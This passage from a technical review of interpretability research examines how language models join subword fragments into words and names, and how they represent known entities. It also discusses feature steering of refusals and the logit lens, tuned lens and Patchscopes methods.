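The words "fo|lder" (0.94) and "fo|od" (0.51) share their first fragment, so attention at the last position draws on the same "fo" in both runs. Its output could still differ, because the last fragment influences where attention goes. Busigin and Pinter therefore compared the attention outputs in Layer 1, the model's second layer. The average similarity was 0.95 for pairs of words that share a first fragment and 0.74 for words with different first fragments. Because the attention outputs are so similar when the first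 fragment is shared, the difference between "folder" and "food" must come mostly from the processing of "lder" and "od" at their own position.

The results for more than 6,000 pairs of each kind fit this reasoning:

| Shared fragment | Example | Gap closed by attention | Gap closed by feed-forward layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last | "po\|or", "err\|or" | 53% (Layer 1) | 28% (peak, Layer 2) |
| First | "fo\|lder", "fo\|od" | 1% (Layer 1) | 53% (Layer 1) |

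The patches also changed the model's predictions. When Busigin and Pinter patched attention in pairs that share the last fragment, the model's top prediction matched its top prediction for the successful intact word in 27.6 per cent of cases, up from 3.5 per cent. The feed-forward patch in pairs that share the first fragment had a similar effect. Patches from unrelated words hardly changed how often the predictions matched.

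Attention must matter for "po|or", because nothing else could bring in the first fragment. The experiment shows when it matters. Patching anything in Layer 0 had no effect, and attention after Layer 1 added little.

It is less clear whether the Layer 1 feed-forward layer joins the fragments. Its output in the "fo|lder" run may mainly carry information about "lder", which later layers could then join to the "fo" already in the receiving run. A useful control would patch in the output from "ho|lder" instead. If that also moved "fo|od" towards "folder", the patch would be carrying the fragment "lder" rather than the whole word. Busigin and Pinter's control with unrelated words doesn't test this.

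They also set feed-forward outputs at the last position to zero. Doing this in Layer 1 lowered the average canonicity of successful splits from 0.95 to 0.78, and Layer 0 had a comparable effect. After Layer 3, the loss was negligible. The early feed-forward layers matter, but 0.78 is still well above the average for the worst fifth of splits, so no single one of these layers is solely responsible for the high canonicity.

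Another control tested whether Layer 1 attention does the same for any two neighbouring words. Busigin and Pinter patched it between phrases such as "the cat" and "a cat", using a similarity measure that doesn't need an intact version. The patch closed 6.2 per cent of the gap, against 50.8 per cent for split words on the same measure. However, "the" and "a" hardly change what "cat" means. *Star Wars* would be a harder comparison, because its two tokens are ordinary words that have a distinct meaning together. The control therefore doesn't show whether this attention joins only fragments of words or also whole words that form a name.

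### The signal from attention

Three of Layer 1's attention heads account for most of the effect. Patching head 27 alone closes 17 per cent of the gap, and patching heads 24 and 28 together closes 7 per cent. Patching all three closes 39 per cent, much more than the 24 per cent those separate results add up to, so the heads seem to work together. Nearly all the effect comes from the value vectors at the first fragment, which determine what information a head passes on. Changing which positions the heads attend to makes almost no difference.

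The heads' outputs point slightly towards the intact word's embedding, with an average cosine similarity of 0.053, compared with −0.01 for the other heads. This signal is weak but stronger than chance would suggest, since two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a similarity within about 0.016 of zero. The similarity between the three heads' combined output and the embedding also predicts moderately well whether the reconstruction will succeed (a rank correlation of 0.52). Busigin and Pinter conclude that attention adds a weak signal that depends on the first fragment, and that the feed-forward layer combines this signal with the last fragment.

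### Does the feed-forward layer look words up?

The idea that a feed-forward layer works as a memory comes largely from Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. Leaving out bias terms, they write the layer's output as

$$\text{FF}(x) = \sum_i m_i\, v_i, \qquad m_i = f(x \cdot k_i)$$

Each key $k_i$ responds to some pattern in the input, and the nonlinear function $f$ turns the match into a coefficient $m_i$, which determines how much of the value vector $v_i$ the layer adds. Human experts examined the 25 texts that most activated each of 160 keys in a 16-layer model, and found at least one recurring pattern for every key. In the lower layers, the patterns were mostly superficial, such as every text ending in "substitutes".

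The evidence about values is weaker in the lower layers, where models seem to join fragments. Geva, Schuster and colleagues took the text that most activated each key and tested whether the matching value vector favoured the token that came next. Agreement was close to zero in layers 1 to 10. In higher layers it reached only 3.5 per cent, though this was far above chance. The test could easily miss a value that helps to join a word's fragments, because such a value would represent the current word rather than predict the next one.

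*What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) recounts how later researchers extended the idea from textual patterns to facts. Other papers, including *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), still use it as a general description of the layer.

Busigin and Pinter claim to have ruled out a discrete version of this account for individual inputs. They multiplied the Layer 1 feed-forward output at the last fragment by a factor $\alpha$ between 0 and 4. Canonicity rose smoothly from 0.78 at $\alpha = 0$ to 0.95 at $\alpha = 1$ and then declined. They argue that a discrete lookup would have produced a threshold, a plateau or a step.

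This doesn't follow. The layer has already selected its memories by the time the researcher scales its output, so the scaling multiplies every coefficient equally:

$$\alpha\,\text{FF}(x) = \sum_i (\alpha\, m_i)\, v_i$$

Even a perfect dictionary would respond smoothly to this. Suppose the layer recognised "po|or" and returned a single stored vector $v$ for "poor". Suppose also that the rest of the hidden state is a vector $h$ of the same length, at right angles to $v$. If later layers are ignored, the similarity between the scaled result $h + \alpha v$ and the correct result $h + v$ is

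$$\frac{1+\alpha}{\sqrt{2\,(1+\alpha^2)}}$$

This gives 0.71 at $\alpha = 0$, 0.95 at $\alpha = 0.5$, 1 at $\alpha = 1$, 0.95 at $\alpha = 2$ and 0.86 at $\alpha = 4$. A discrete lookup would therefore produce the same kind of smooth rise and fall that Busigin and Pinter observed. A better test would vary the layer's input, for example by gradually replacing the attention signal from "po" with the one from "err", and check whether the output changes gradually or jumps.

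Even a gradual change would be evidence only against a strict dictionary, which the original thesis does not describe. Geva, Schuster and colleagues found that a typical input activates 10 to 50 per cent of the 4,096 memories in a layer. In at least 68 per cent of cases, the layer's top prediction differed from that of every individual memory. However, they suggest that single memories may store very common patterns. Kaplan and colleagues likewise describe a "soft" lexicon that combines several vectors and may store a word in more than one layer.

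Some form of storage also seems necessary, because no general rule turns fragments such as "ort" and "astern" into "northeastern". Kaplan and colleagues tested whether Llama 2 distinguishes real words from nonsense made by shuffling their tokens. A simple classifier trained on the hidden state at the last token reached 89 per cent accuracy at layer 13. For words of at least three tokens, the state at the second-to-last token gave only 61 per cent accuracy, which suggests that the model responds to the complete word and not just to familiar neighbouring fragments.

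### Longer words

Names often have more than two tokens, so it matters how the process changes with the number of tokens. Busigin and Pinter extended their pairs to words of up to six fragments that differ only in the first, such as "ant|ic|ipa|tion" and "part|ic|ipa|tion". They patched the whole hidden state at the last fragment, one layer at a time, and recorded the layer at which this closed 80 per cent of the gap. It was Layer 2 for words of two fragments, Layer 5 for three or four, and Layer 6 for six.

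The position of the differing fragment matters as well as the number of fragments. In three-fragment words that differed only in the middle fragment, the patch reached 80 per cent at Layer 3 instead of Layer 5. The differing fragment was closer to the end, so its information arrived sooner.

Some of this information passes through the fragments in between. The researchers tested this by taking the states at the middle fragments from a failed run and putting them into the successful run. The middle fragments are identical in both runs, so any damage must come from information that reached their states from the first fragment. Each middle position mattered for a window of two or three layers, and the window came about one layer later at each successive position. Busigin and Pinter call these positions relays.

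Replacing all the middle states at Layer 2 lowered canonicity by 9 per cent in three-fragment words and by 21 per cent in five-fragment words. These figures understate the damage somewhat, because canonicity stays well above zero even when the model reconstructs the wrong word. In five-fragment words, replacing the middle states together had 1.6 times the summed effect of replacing them separately, so they can partly substitute for one another as relays. An experiment that damages only one middle token of a name may therefore underestimate that token's importance.

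### Twelve models

Busigin and Pinter found the same two stages in twelve models from eight families: attention brings in the earlier fragment, and feed-forward layers then process it. How many layers this takes depends on how a model encodes the order of its tokens. Some models, such as GPT-2, add a learned vector for each absolute position to the token's embedding. Others, including Llama 2, use rotary position embeddings (RoPE), which make attention depend on the distance between tokens. ALiBi, another method based on distance, lowers attention scores in proportion to it. The table shows the first layer at which patching the last position closed 80 per cent of the gap:

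| Positional encoding | Models tested | Two fragments | Three fragments | Four fragments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE | 6 | 1–3 | 2–5 | 5–6 |
| ALiBi (BLOOM-7B1) | 1 | 5 | 10 | 17 |
| Learned absolute positions | 5 | 5–10 | 8–14 | 11–17 |

In the paper's summary, RoPE models take 1 to 5 layers, and models with learned positions take 5 to 10. For two-fragment words, the RoPE models need no layers beyond Layer 3.

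These numbers mark when enough information has reached the last position, which may be before the model has joined the word. For example, "po|or" and "err|or" differ only in their first fragment, so a patch that delivers "po" may be enough, because later layers can combine it with "or". In GPT-J, the threshold falls at Layer 1. Attention and the feed-forward layer run in parallel in this model, so the feed-forward layer cannot yet have used what attention fetched in that layer. Busigin and Pinter tested the feed-forward stage separately by patching its outputs from failed runs into successful ones, and found the most damage during attention's transfer or just after it.

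No other property compared, including size, depth and training data, separates the two groups. The tokenizer comes close, since all five models with learned positions use GPT-2's and GPT-J is the only RoPE model that does. Comparing two models trained on the same data makes size a less likely explanation for the difference. Pythia-1B, with RoPE, closes 59.9 per cent of the gap by Layer 1, while the slightly larger GPT-Neo 1.3B, with learned positions, closes 4.0 per cent.

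Busigin and Pinter suggest that models with learned positions need several layers to work out which token comes immediately before another, but they haven't tested this. Kamoda and colleagues found that attention in GPT-2's first layer already favours nearby tokens, which complicates the explanation. But that preference may not be precise enough to pick out the preceding token, and the two studies used different sizes of GPT-2.

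The difference may help explain why early attention had a strong effect on factual recall in GPT-J but not in GPT-2 XL, which Meng and colleagues tentatively attributed to the number of layers. The difference can't explain why early attention stood out more in Qwen than in Llama, since both use RoPE.

Models that go through the same stages can still produce different vectors. Busigin and Pinter put Gemma 2 and Llama 2 in the same group because both combine a word's fragments within a few layers. *Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models* (2025) compared the vector of the intact word with the sum of its fragments' vectors, and found a difference between model families. In Gemma 2 and Aya, a linear map could align the sum with the whole word when the fragments had been processed separately. In Llama models, this worked well only when the fragments had been processed together.

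### Predicting failure from early layers

If the early layers largely settle the outcome, a probe of those layers should predict it. Busigin and Pinter built a probe by subtracting the average hidden state of the fifth of splits with the lowest canonicity from that of the fifth with the highest. They scored new splits by how far their hidden states lay in the resulting direction. At Layer 2 of Llama 2 7B, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.94 on isolated words, meaning that a randomly chosen success would score higher than a randomly chosen failure 94% of the time (random guessing would give 0.5). On split words in Wikipedia sentences, the same probe reached 0.91, and one trained on such sentences reached 0.97.

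Across the twelve models, the AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.94 for isolated words and from 0.86 to 0.99 for words in sentences. These figures exclude the middle 60 per cent of splits, where success is hardest to tell from failure, so performance on ordinary inputs would probably be worse.

The probe may also be recognising last fragments that usually cause trouble, rather than detecting whether the fragments have been joined. Several of the worst splits that Busigin and Pinter list end in a single letter, such as "show|n", "media|n" and "corpo|r". They kept splits of the same word from appearing in both training and test data, but different words with the same last fragment could still appear in both. Testing the probe on pairs that share a last fragment, such as "po|or" and "err|or", would control for this.

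### From words to names

Busigin and Pinter's main experiments use only lowercase English words that also exist as single tokens, and the researchers say their method cannot show whether names work the same way. More importantly, the signal from attention points slightly towards the embedding of the intact word, and "Pietro Mennea" has no single embedding of its own. If the signal for a name points anywhere specific, it must point towards something the model learned another way.

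Names also differ from artificially split words in how often their split forms appear in the training data. "Po|or" is rare there because the tokenizer normally encodes "poor" as one token, whereas "Piet|ro" appears in that form whenever the name does. Frequent names could therefore be easier for the model to join than artificial splits, perhaps through pathways specific to those names, which rare names might lack.

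The evidence on real names is consistent with a similar process but less direct. Kamoda and colleagues' "Jackson" example shows that first-layer attention favours likely first names, and Feucht and colleagues found token erasure at the end of named entities as well as ordinary words. Neither finding comes from an intervention on a name. Feucht and colleagues also tested only known entities, so their results leave open what happens with a plausible but invented town or a person who isn't famous. A model might join the fragments of such a name just as well but have no information to retrieve about the town or person.

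## Neurons, features and clusters that mark a known entity

In *Fact Finding*, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) tried to explain neuron by neuron how Pythia 2.8B recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. Unlike most of the research on split words, they intervened on real names, although they studied only this one kind of fact. They identified layers that are enough to look up the sport, but couldn't work out how the neurons in those layers do it.

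### Looking up an athlete's sport

The researchers at Google DeepMind used 1,500 athletes who play baseball, basketball or American football, all of whom the model matched to the right sport with a probability above 50 per cent. Each prompt gave one worked example about golf, followed by a line such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". The researchers then simplified the model step by step and checked how often it still picked the right sport.

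They first replaced everything from layer 16 onwards (counting from 0) with a linear classifier applied to the last subject token. They built this classifier from the weights of an attention head that carries the sport to the end of the prompt, so they didn't have to train it. Next they gave the model only the athlete's name and replaced all attention outputs from layer 2 onwards with their averages.

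| What remains of the model | Correct sport |
|---|---|
| Everything | 100% |
| Layers 0 to 15 and the classifier | 98% |
| Name only, no attention after layer 1, many feed-forward layers | up to 94% |
| The same, but stopping after layer 6 | 85% |

For names of two tokens, they could replace the first two layers with a sum of two vectors, one for the first name and one for the surname. Feed-forward layers 2 to 6 still turned this sum into the right sport for 86 per cent of a filtered set of athletes. The first two attention layers therefore seem to combine the tokens, and the next five feed-forward layers look up the sport. This agrees with Busigin and Pinter's finding that models with rotary position embeddings, such as Pythia, need only a few layers to join two fragments.

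This is evidence about what the model uses, because the classifier comes from a head that the model relies on to answer. But it shows only that the simplified route is sufficient. Accuracy over three sports can also stay high when the signal is weakened, because the right sport may still score highest. A state from which the classifier can extract "basketball" need not identify Michael Jordan as an individual.

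### Why the neurons stayed unreadable

The sum of two name vectors is a poor basis for recall. Suppose a linear classifier gives each name a basketball score. Because the score of a sum is the sum of the scores,

$$s(\text{Michael Jordan}) + s(\text{Tim Duncan}) = s(\text{Michael Duncan}) + s(\text{Tim Jordan})$$

If both real players score above some threshold, at least one of the invented names must too. The feed-forward layers need their nonlinearity to avoid this, and the researchers tested two ideas about how the layers use it.

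The simpler idea was that individual neurons recognise whole names. Such a neuron would activate only when it detects both "Michael" and "Jordan", and it would then add every fact about him to the hidden state. Google DeepMind tested this by measuring how much more a neuron responds to the combination than to its parts:

$$\text{excess} = E(A,B) - E(\neg A,B) - E(A,\neg B) + E(\neg A,\neg B)$$

Here $E$ is the neuron's average activation, $A$ means that the first name is "Michael", and $B$ means that the surname is "Jordan". The excess is zero if a neuron simply adds the two signals and positive if it requires both. The neurons that feed the sport-reading head had a positive excess, but their own nonlinearity typically produced only about 23 per cent of it. Most of the excess was already in their input, so earlier layers had done much of the combining.

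The idea also failed a test with nine facts about Michael Jordan. If one set of neurons supplied all the model's facts about him, the neurons that affect its answer about his sport should also affect its answers about the other facts. The researchers removed neurons one at a time and found that a neuron's effect on one fact was barely correlated with its effect on another. The only moderate correlation was between the year the NBA drafted him and the year of an Olympic Games, perhaps because both answers are years.

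The other idea divides the work into two stages. Early layers would "hash" each name, turning it into an almost arbitrary vector at right angles to the vectors for other names, and later layers would look up the sport. The sport should then be unreadable from the early layers, but a linear probe improved fairly smoothly from layer to layer, with a larger jump between layers 4 and 5. The feed-forward outputs were also larger for known names than for unknown ones, whereas a pure hash would treat both alike. A looser version could still be right, because the layers do gradually break up the linear structure of the sum. The researchers found this version very hard to confirm or refute.

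A few neurons did have a recognisable role. One in layer 5 was usually more active for baseball players than for other athletes (AUROC 0.893). Replacing its output with its average raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284, so the model uses it. But the neuron also responded to "External" in the Wikipedia heading "External links", and to "goal" in "goalkeeping".

Nanda and colleagues blame their failure mainly on the task. Knowing that Tim Duncan plays basketball doesn't help anyone infer that George Brett plays baseball, so the model has to memorise each athlete separately. Training is therefore unlikely to produce intermediate steps that a person could interpret. They admit that they may also have had too little data, because there are many ways to explain 1,500 facts using five layers with about 10,000 neurons each. They recommend treating these layers as a lookup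 table and studying the representations it produces.

### Single neurons for famous entities

Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, nevertheless report that single neurons can give access to a model's knowledge about an entity. They call these neurons entity cells, after the "grandmother cell", a hypothetical brain cell that responds to one particular person.

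For each of 200 popular entities, they used prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump" and recorded every neuron's activation at the last subject token. They then ranked the neurons by

$$S = \frac{\bar z^{\,2}}{\mathrm{sd}(z)}$$

where $z$ is the activation relative to its usual level on general prompts. The score favours neurons that respond strongly and consistently to the entity. In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, the top neuron was in layers 0 to 5 for 99 per cent of the entities.

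Yona and colleagues tested whether the model uses these neurons by multiplying the neurons' activations by factors as low as −3. In one example, this reduced a score for recalling facts about Barack Obama from 1 to 0.123, while the score for Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 neurons, 131 showed this kind of selective effect.

They also tried to evoke an entity that the prompt doesn't mention. They replaced the name in a question with "X", set the hidden state there to the average for all entities, and activated one entity's neurons. They tested this on 109 questions that the model could answer with the name present. For 63.3 per cent of them, the model's top five predictions included the first token of a correct answer, compared with 1.8 per cent when the neurons were for the wrong entity. Activating one neuron worked almost as well as activating several.

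The large gap between the right and wrong neurons is good evidence that later layers can use this signal to retrieve facts, but weaker evidence that they depend on it in ordinary runs. Multiplying an activation by −3 is the same as subtracting the neuron's contribution four times, whereas removing it would mean subtracting it once. In the placeholder test, the researchers chose the strength separately for each entity, from values up to 200 times the normal difference from the average. They acknowledge that this may make the results look too good.

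It is also uncertain whether each neuron represents an entity or a word. In the published list, Japan and the Empire of Japan share a neuron, as do Madrid and Atlético de Madrid, and Troy and Helen of Troy. The names in each pair end in the same word, and the researchers examined each name at its last word. But the last word can't explain why Mexico and New Mexico have different neurons, or why the neuron for Paris also responds to the city's name in other languages.

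The two projects' results may conflict less than they seem to. Yona and colleagues chose very popular entities, many with one-word names, so the model may not need to join words to identify them. A model could have dedicated neurons for such entities and represent each of the others across many neurons. The difference in models may also matter, since the causal effects were weaker and less consistent outside Qwen2.5. Still, if one neuron in layers 2 to 6 of Pythia supplied most facts about Michael Jordan, it should have stood out in the test with nine facts, but no neuron did.

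### Features for known and unknown names

If neurons take part in many unrelated computations, the hidden state may be easier to interpret when divided into other components. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to approximate each hidden state as a weighted sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. The dictionary entries, called features or latents, often each respond to one recognisable thing, such as a topic or a kind of name.

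Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used this method to look for features that distinguish entities a model knows from those it doesn't. They asked Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and left out entities that met neither criterion.

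For each feature $j$, they compared how often it was active at the last token of known and unknown names:

$$s_j^{\text{known}} = f_j^{\text{known}} - f_j^{\text{unknown}}$$

A feature that is active for every known entity and no unknown one scores 1. The researchers scored each feature separately on the four types of entity and selected the one with the highest minimum score, so that it had to work for cities as well as songs. They chose a feature for unknown entities in the same way. The best features were in the middle layers, and scores levelled off around layer 9 in the smaller model. The feature for unknown entities is active for "Michael Joordan" and for the invented Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine".

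These scores show only that the distinction exists in the hidden states. To test its effect on behaviour, Ferrando and colleagues added a multiple of a feature's vector $d_j$ to the hidden state, an intervention called steering:

$$x^{\text{new}} = x + \alpha\, d_j$$

Without steering, the chat version of the smaller model declined to answer some of 100 questions about unknown entities and invented answers to others. Adding the "unknown" feature made it refuse almost every time, while adding the "known" feature slightly reduced refusals. In individual examples, adding the "unknown" feature made the model refuse a question about a famous basketball player, and adding the "known" feature made it invent facts about a player who doesn't exist. The effects were similar but weaker in the 9-billion-parameter model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

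The added vectors were about twice as long as the hidden states, so the model was far from its normal operating range. A more convincing test of whether the model normally uses the "unknown" feature was to alter the weights so that no component could write in that feature's direction. Refusals fell sharply, so the model seems to rely on this direction when it declines to answer. The researchers had found the feature in the base model, which had not been through chat training. They suggest that chat training taught the model to base refusals on a distinction it already made.

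Recognizing an entity may also affect how the model retrieves facts about it. Attention heads that carry an entity's attributes to the end of the prompt attended more to known names than to unknown ones. Steering with the "unknown" feature reduced this attention even when the name was famous, and steering with the "known" feature increased it. A model could therefore fail to recall a fact because these heads attend too little to the name or because the name's hidden state lacks the information.

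### Recognising a name without knowing the answer

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found related features in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Their method replaces the model's feed-forward neurons with about 30 million features and traces how these influence one another on a particular prompt. Because the replacement only approximates the original model, they tested their conclusions by changing features in the original.

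When a user asks which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model apologises that it can't find a sports figure of that name. The tracing suggests that "can't answer" features are active by default when a user asks the assistant a question, and that features for unfamiliar names strengthen them. When the question is about Michael Jordan, features specific to him activate more general features for known entities and known answers, which inhibit the "can't answer" features.

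Interventions supported much of this account. Strengthening the "known" features in the Batkin prompt made the model name a seemingly random sport, in some cases chess. Weakening the "known answer" features in the Jordan prompt sometimes produced replies such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified". But activating the features for unfamiliar names didn't make the model refuse the question about Jordan, whereas Ferrando and colleagues had made Gemma refuse a question about a famous player. Lindsey and colleagues also needed interventions that were strong compared with the features' normal activity, and they conclude that they found only part of the mechanism.

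Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper on image recognition that he didn't write. Several "known" features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and suppressing them eventually made the model refuse. Recognising Karpathy's name apparently led the model to answer even though it couldn't name one of his papers. A "known entity" feature is therefore evidence that the model recognises a name, but weak evidence that it can supply any particular fact about the person.

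*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) searched all 32,768 features of a sparse autoencoder and found several associated with refusals, but no general marker of wrong answers. The features most associated with wrong answers reflected the topic, the phrasing or the format of an attempted answer. The autoencoder describes each state with only 50 features and may miss a general signal of wrong answers, so the model could still have one.

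Ferrando and colleagues had more success when they compared wrong answers with correct ones. In a chat version of the original 2-billion-parameter Gemma, one feature separated the two before the model began to answer. Its AUROC was 0.732, which is far too low to show reliably which answers the model has invented. In ordinary text, the feature activates on phrases about missing information, such as a fire whose cause "remains under investigation", so it may represent uncertainty in general.

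### Mentions that cluster by entity

Recognizing that an entity is known is different from identifying which entity it is. A feature for known entities could be equally active for Georgia the country and Georgia the American state. In *On Entity Identification in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) tested whether hidden states distinguish such cases, and whether different names for the same entity produce similar states.

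The study used about 160,000 English sentences and five models: GPT-2, two sizes of Llama 2, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. For each mention of an entity, it took the hidden state at the last token. These models process each token using only the text before it, so the study presented each sentence twice and took the hidden state from the second copy, where the whole sentence was available as context. Entity information may therefore appear at different layers when a sentence is presented only once.

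Each entity gets an F1 score based on whether its mentions lie close together and whether mentions of other entities stay out of the cluster. An F1 of 1 means perfect separation. F1 is plotted against the difficulty of the mentions, and the area under this curve (AUC) is the entity's overall score. This AUC is not AUROC, so 0.5 doesn't mean chance.

The models scored about 0.8 to 0.9 on ambiguous names such as "Georgia", and 0.66 to 0.8 on entities with varied names. They did worst when an entity's names had almost nothing in common. For example, Llama 2 7B had an F1 of 0.5 on the basketball team Saski Baskonia, also known as "Taugrés".

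In that model, the AUC for ambiguous names rose from 0.38 at layer 0 to 0.87 at layer 8. For varied names, it rose from 0.3 to 0.81, then fell in later layers. Across the models, separation peaked about a fifth of the way through the layers. This is slightly later than the layers where Llama 2 combines the fragments of short words, as expected if models join the fragments of a name before identifying the entity. But the doubled sentences make the comparison uncertain.

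Sakata and colleagues conclude that the models represent entities in a small linear subspace, because 20 dimensions gave an F1 of 0.90 in Llama 2 7B, only 3 per cent below the score with all 4,096. However, they found these dimensions with linear discriminant analysis, which uses the entity labels to choose the directions that best separate the groups. They compared the result with random vectors that had only 20 dimensions from the start. A fairer control would apply the same analysis to random vectors with 4,096 dimensions to check how much separation the analysis can create by itself.

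The clusters show that the hidden states contain information about identity, but not that the model uses it. The score also depends on which entities are in the data. If Michelle Obama were missing, a model could confuse her with Barack Obama without affecting the score.

Two further experiments looked for a connection with the model's behaviour. When Llama 2 7B completed sentences such as "[X] was founded in" with different names for the same organisation, its most common answer made up 71 per cent of its answers if the names were similar, but only 39 per cent if they were very different. Sakata and colleagues attribute the inconsistency to poorly separated representations. An unfamiliar alias could also cause both the inconsistency and the poor separation, because the model might not know what it refers to.

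The other experiment patched the hidden state of a mention into a prompt that asked Llama 2 13B which of two entities it referred to. With states from early layers, the model chose correctly about 74 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent by chance, which shows that the model can use the identity information in a state taken from another run. But an entity's F1 score correlated only weakly with the model's accuracy (about 0.18), so how well an entity's mentions cluster is a poor predictor of whether the model will identify it correctly.

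## Reading a hidden state as text: vocabulary projection and Patchscopes

Vocabulary projection and Patchscopes turn a hidden state into words without a preset list of answers. A researcher has to choose the possible answers before training a probe, and when Sakata and colleagues patched a mention's hidden state into a second prompt, Llama 2 had only two entities to choose from. Vocabulary projection converts the state directly into scores for the tokens in the model's vocabulary, while Patchscopes insert it into a second prompt and have a language model write the answer.

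### The logit lens

A transformer makes its prediction by normalizing the final hidden state and multiplying it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which gives every token in the vocabulary a logit. Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so the logits also follow from any earlier state $h^{\ell}$ plus everything that the later layers add:

$$\text{logits} = \text{LayerNorm}\!\left[h^{\ell} + \sum_{k>\ell} F^{k}\right] W_U$$

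Here $F^{k}$ is the combined output of attention and the feed-forward layer in layer $k$. The logit lens, which dates from 2020, leaves out the sum:

$$\text{LogitLens}(h^{\ell}) = \text{LayerNorm}\!\left[h^{\ell}\right] W_U$$

The result is the prediction the model would make if it skipped its remaining layers. In GPT-2, these predictions move fairly steadily towards the final one from layer to layer. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) lists several discoveries made with lenses of this kind, including that multilingual models pass through English-like states before they produce a word in another language.

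The logit lens works only if the intermediate layers represent tokens in roughly the same directions as the final layer, and nothing in training guarantees this. A model could rotate all its hidden states in one layer and undo the rotation in a later one. Its predictions would stay the same, but the lens would produce meaningless tokens between those layers.

In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found that the method fails in several models. In GPT-Neo 2.7B, it gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21. In BLOOM and a small OPT model, the top token in more than half the layers was often the input token.

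The lens's output can be biased towards certain tokens even when it looks sensible. Belrose and colleagues used KL divergence to measure how much the lens's average predictions differed from those of the final layer. In most layers of GPT-Neo 2.7B, the difference was 4 to 5 bits. By comparison, the average predictions of Pythia models with 160 million and 12 billion parameters differ by only 0.0068 bits.

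### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues corrected for these problems by giving each layer its own affine map, which multiplies the state by a matrix and adds a constant vector:

$$\text{TunedLens}_{\ell}(h^{\ell}) = \text{LogitLens}\!\left(A_{\ell}\,h^{\ell} + b_{\ell}\right)$$

The vector $b_{\ell}$ approximates what the skipped layers add on average, and the matrix $A_{\ell}$ converts the state into the final layer's coordinates. Training adjusts both to minimize the KL divergence between the lens's prediction and the model's final prediction, without changing the model. Because the target is the model's own prediction rather than the true next token, predicting that token more accurately than the model does would not lower the loss.

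The tuned lens predicted text better than the logit lens in every model family tested, with much less bias. When Belrose and colleagues removed the directions in the hidden state that most affect the tuned lens, the model's own output also tended to change a lot. This suggests that the lens draws on information the model uses.

But an accurate prediction from the tuned lens is weak evidence that the model had already reached that prediction, because the map can add knowledge. For example, it could learn that "York" often follows "New" and predict "York" from an early state before any layer of the model had done so. Similarly, *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) reports that when a prompt requires an unstated intermediate step, the tuned lens tends to skip to the final answer instead of showing that step.

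### Why names are difficult for both lenses

Both lenses do worst in the early layers, where models join the fragments of a name. Part of the difficulty is that both lenses estimate the next token, which isn't what a researcher wants to know about a name. The next token after "Diana, Princess of Wales" may well be a comma, in which case a perfect tuned lens would return a comma. Words such as "Hockey" and "Canucks" can still appear in the ranking for Mark Messier as a by-product, because related facts in the state raise their scores.

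Both lenses also output a ranking of single tokens. "Pietro Mennea" is four tokens long, so neither lens could return his full name even if the hidden state fully encoded his identity.

In the earliest layers, most of the model's computation is also still to come. The tuned lens's only nonlinear step before the logits is normalization, so it has much the same limitation as Nanda and colleagues' linear classifier had with the sum of two name vectors. If the hidden state is still little more than such a sum, training the lens further won't help much.

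*Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues, 2026) found that the early layers of GPT-2 Small remained the hardest to match, even with an unrestricted matrix for each layer.

This also affects the evidence for subject enrichment. Some of the rise that Geva and colleagues measured with the logit lens could come from hidden states becoming easier to project into the vocabulary, rather than from the model adding facts to them.

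### How a Patchscope works

*Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun et al.) uses a language model's existing ability to turn hidden states into fluent text. It inserts a hidden state into another prompt designed to elicit the information the researchers want from that state, instead of training a map to the vocabulary.

The state under examination is $h_i^{\ell}$, which the inspected model $\mathcal{M}$ computes at position $i$ and layer $\ell$ when it processes a source prompt $S$. A Patchscope consists of five choices about what to do with that state, written $(T, i^*, f, \mathcal{M}^*, \ell^*)$. The example in this table comes from their tests on GPT-J, except that the layer is an arbitrary choice for illustration:

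| Choice | Symbol | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding prompt | $T$ | "The largest city in x" |
| Position in the decoding prompt | $i^*$ | The last token, "x" |
| Mapping function | $f$ | Identity, which leaves the state unchanged |
| Decoding model | $\mathcal{M}^*$ | GPT-J, the same as the inspected model |
| Decoding layer | $\ell^*$ | 5 |

Suppose the source prompt is a snippet of Wikipedia text that mentions the United States. The procedure then has four steps:

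1. GPT-J processes the snippet, and the researcher saves the hidden state at "States" after some layer, say layer 8.
2. The mapping function transforms the saved state. In this example it does nothing, but if the decoding model had longer or shorter vectors than the inspected model, the function would have to convert one kind into the other.
3. GPT-J processes the decoding prompt up to layer 5.
4. The researcher overwrites the state at "x" with the saved one. GPT-J continues through its remaining layers and writes up to 20 tokens.

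In symbols, the replacement in the fourth step is

$$\bar{h}_{i^*}^{\ell^*} \leftarrow f\!\left(h_i^{\ell}\right)$$

where the bar marks a state in the decoding run. If the new text contains "New York City", the answer is decodable from the state at "States".

Information decoded from a hidden state was not necessarily stored there. Ghandeharioun and colleagues warn that the computation after the patch "can augment the representation with additional information". In this example, the saved state passes through layers 6 to 28 of GPT-J after the patch, so it goes through layers 6 to 8 twice.

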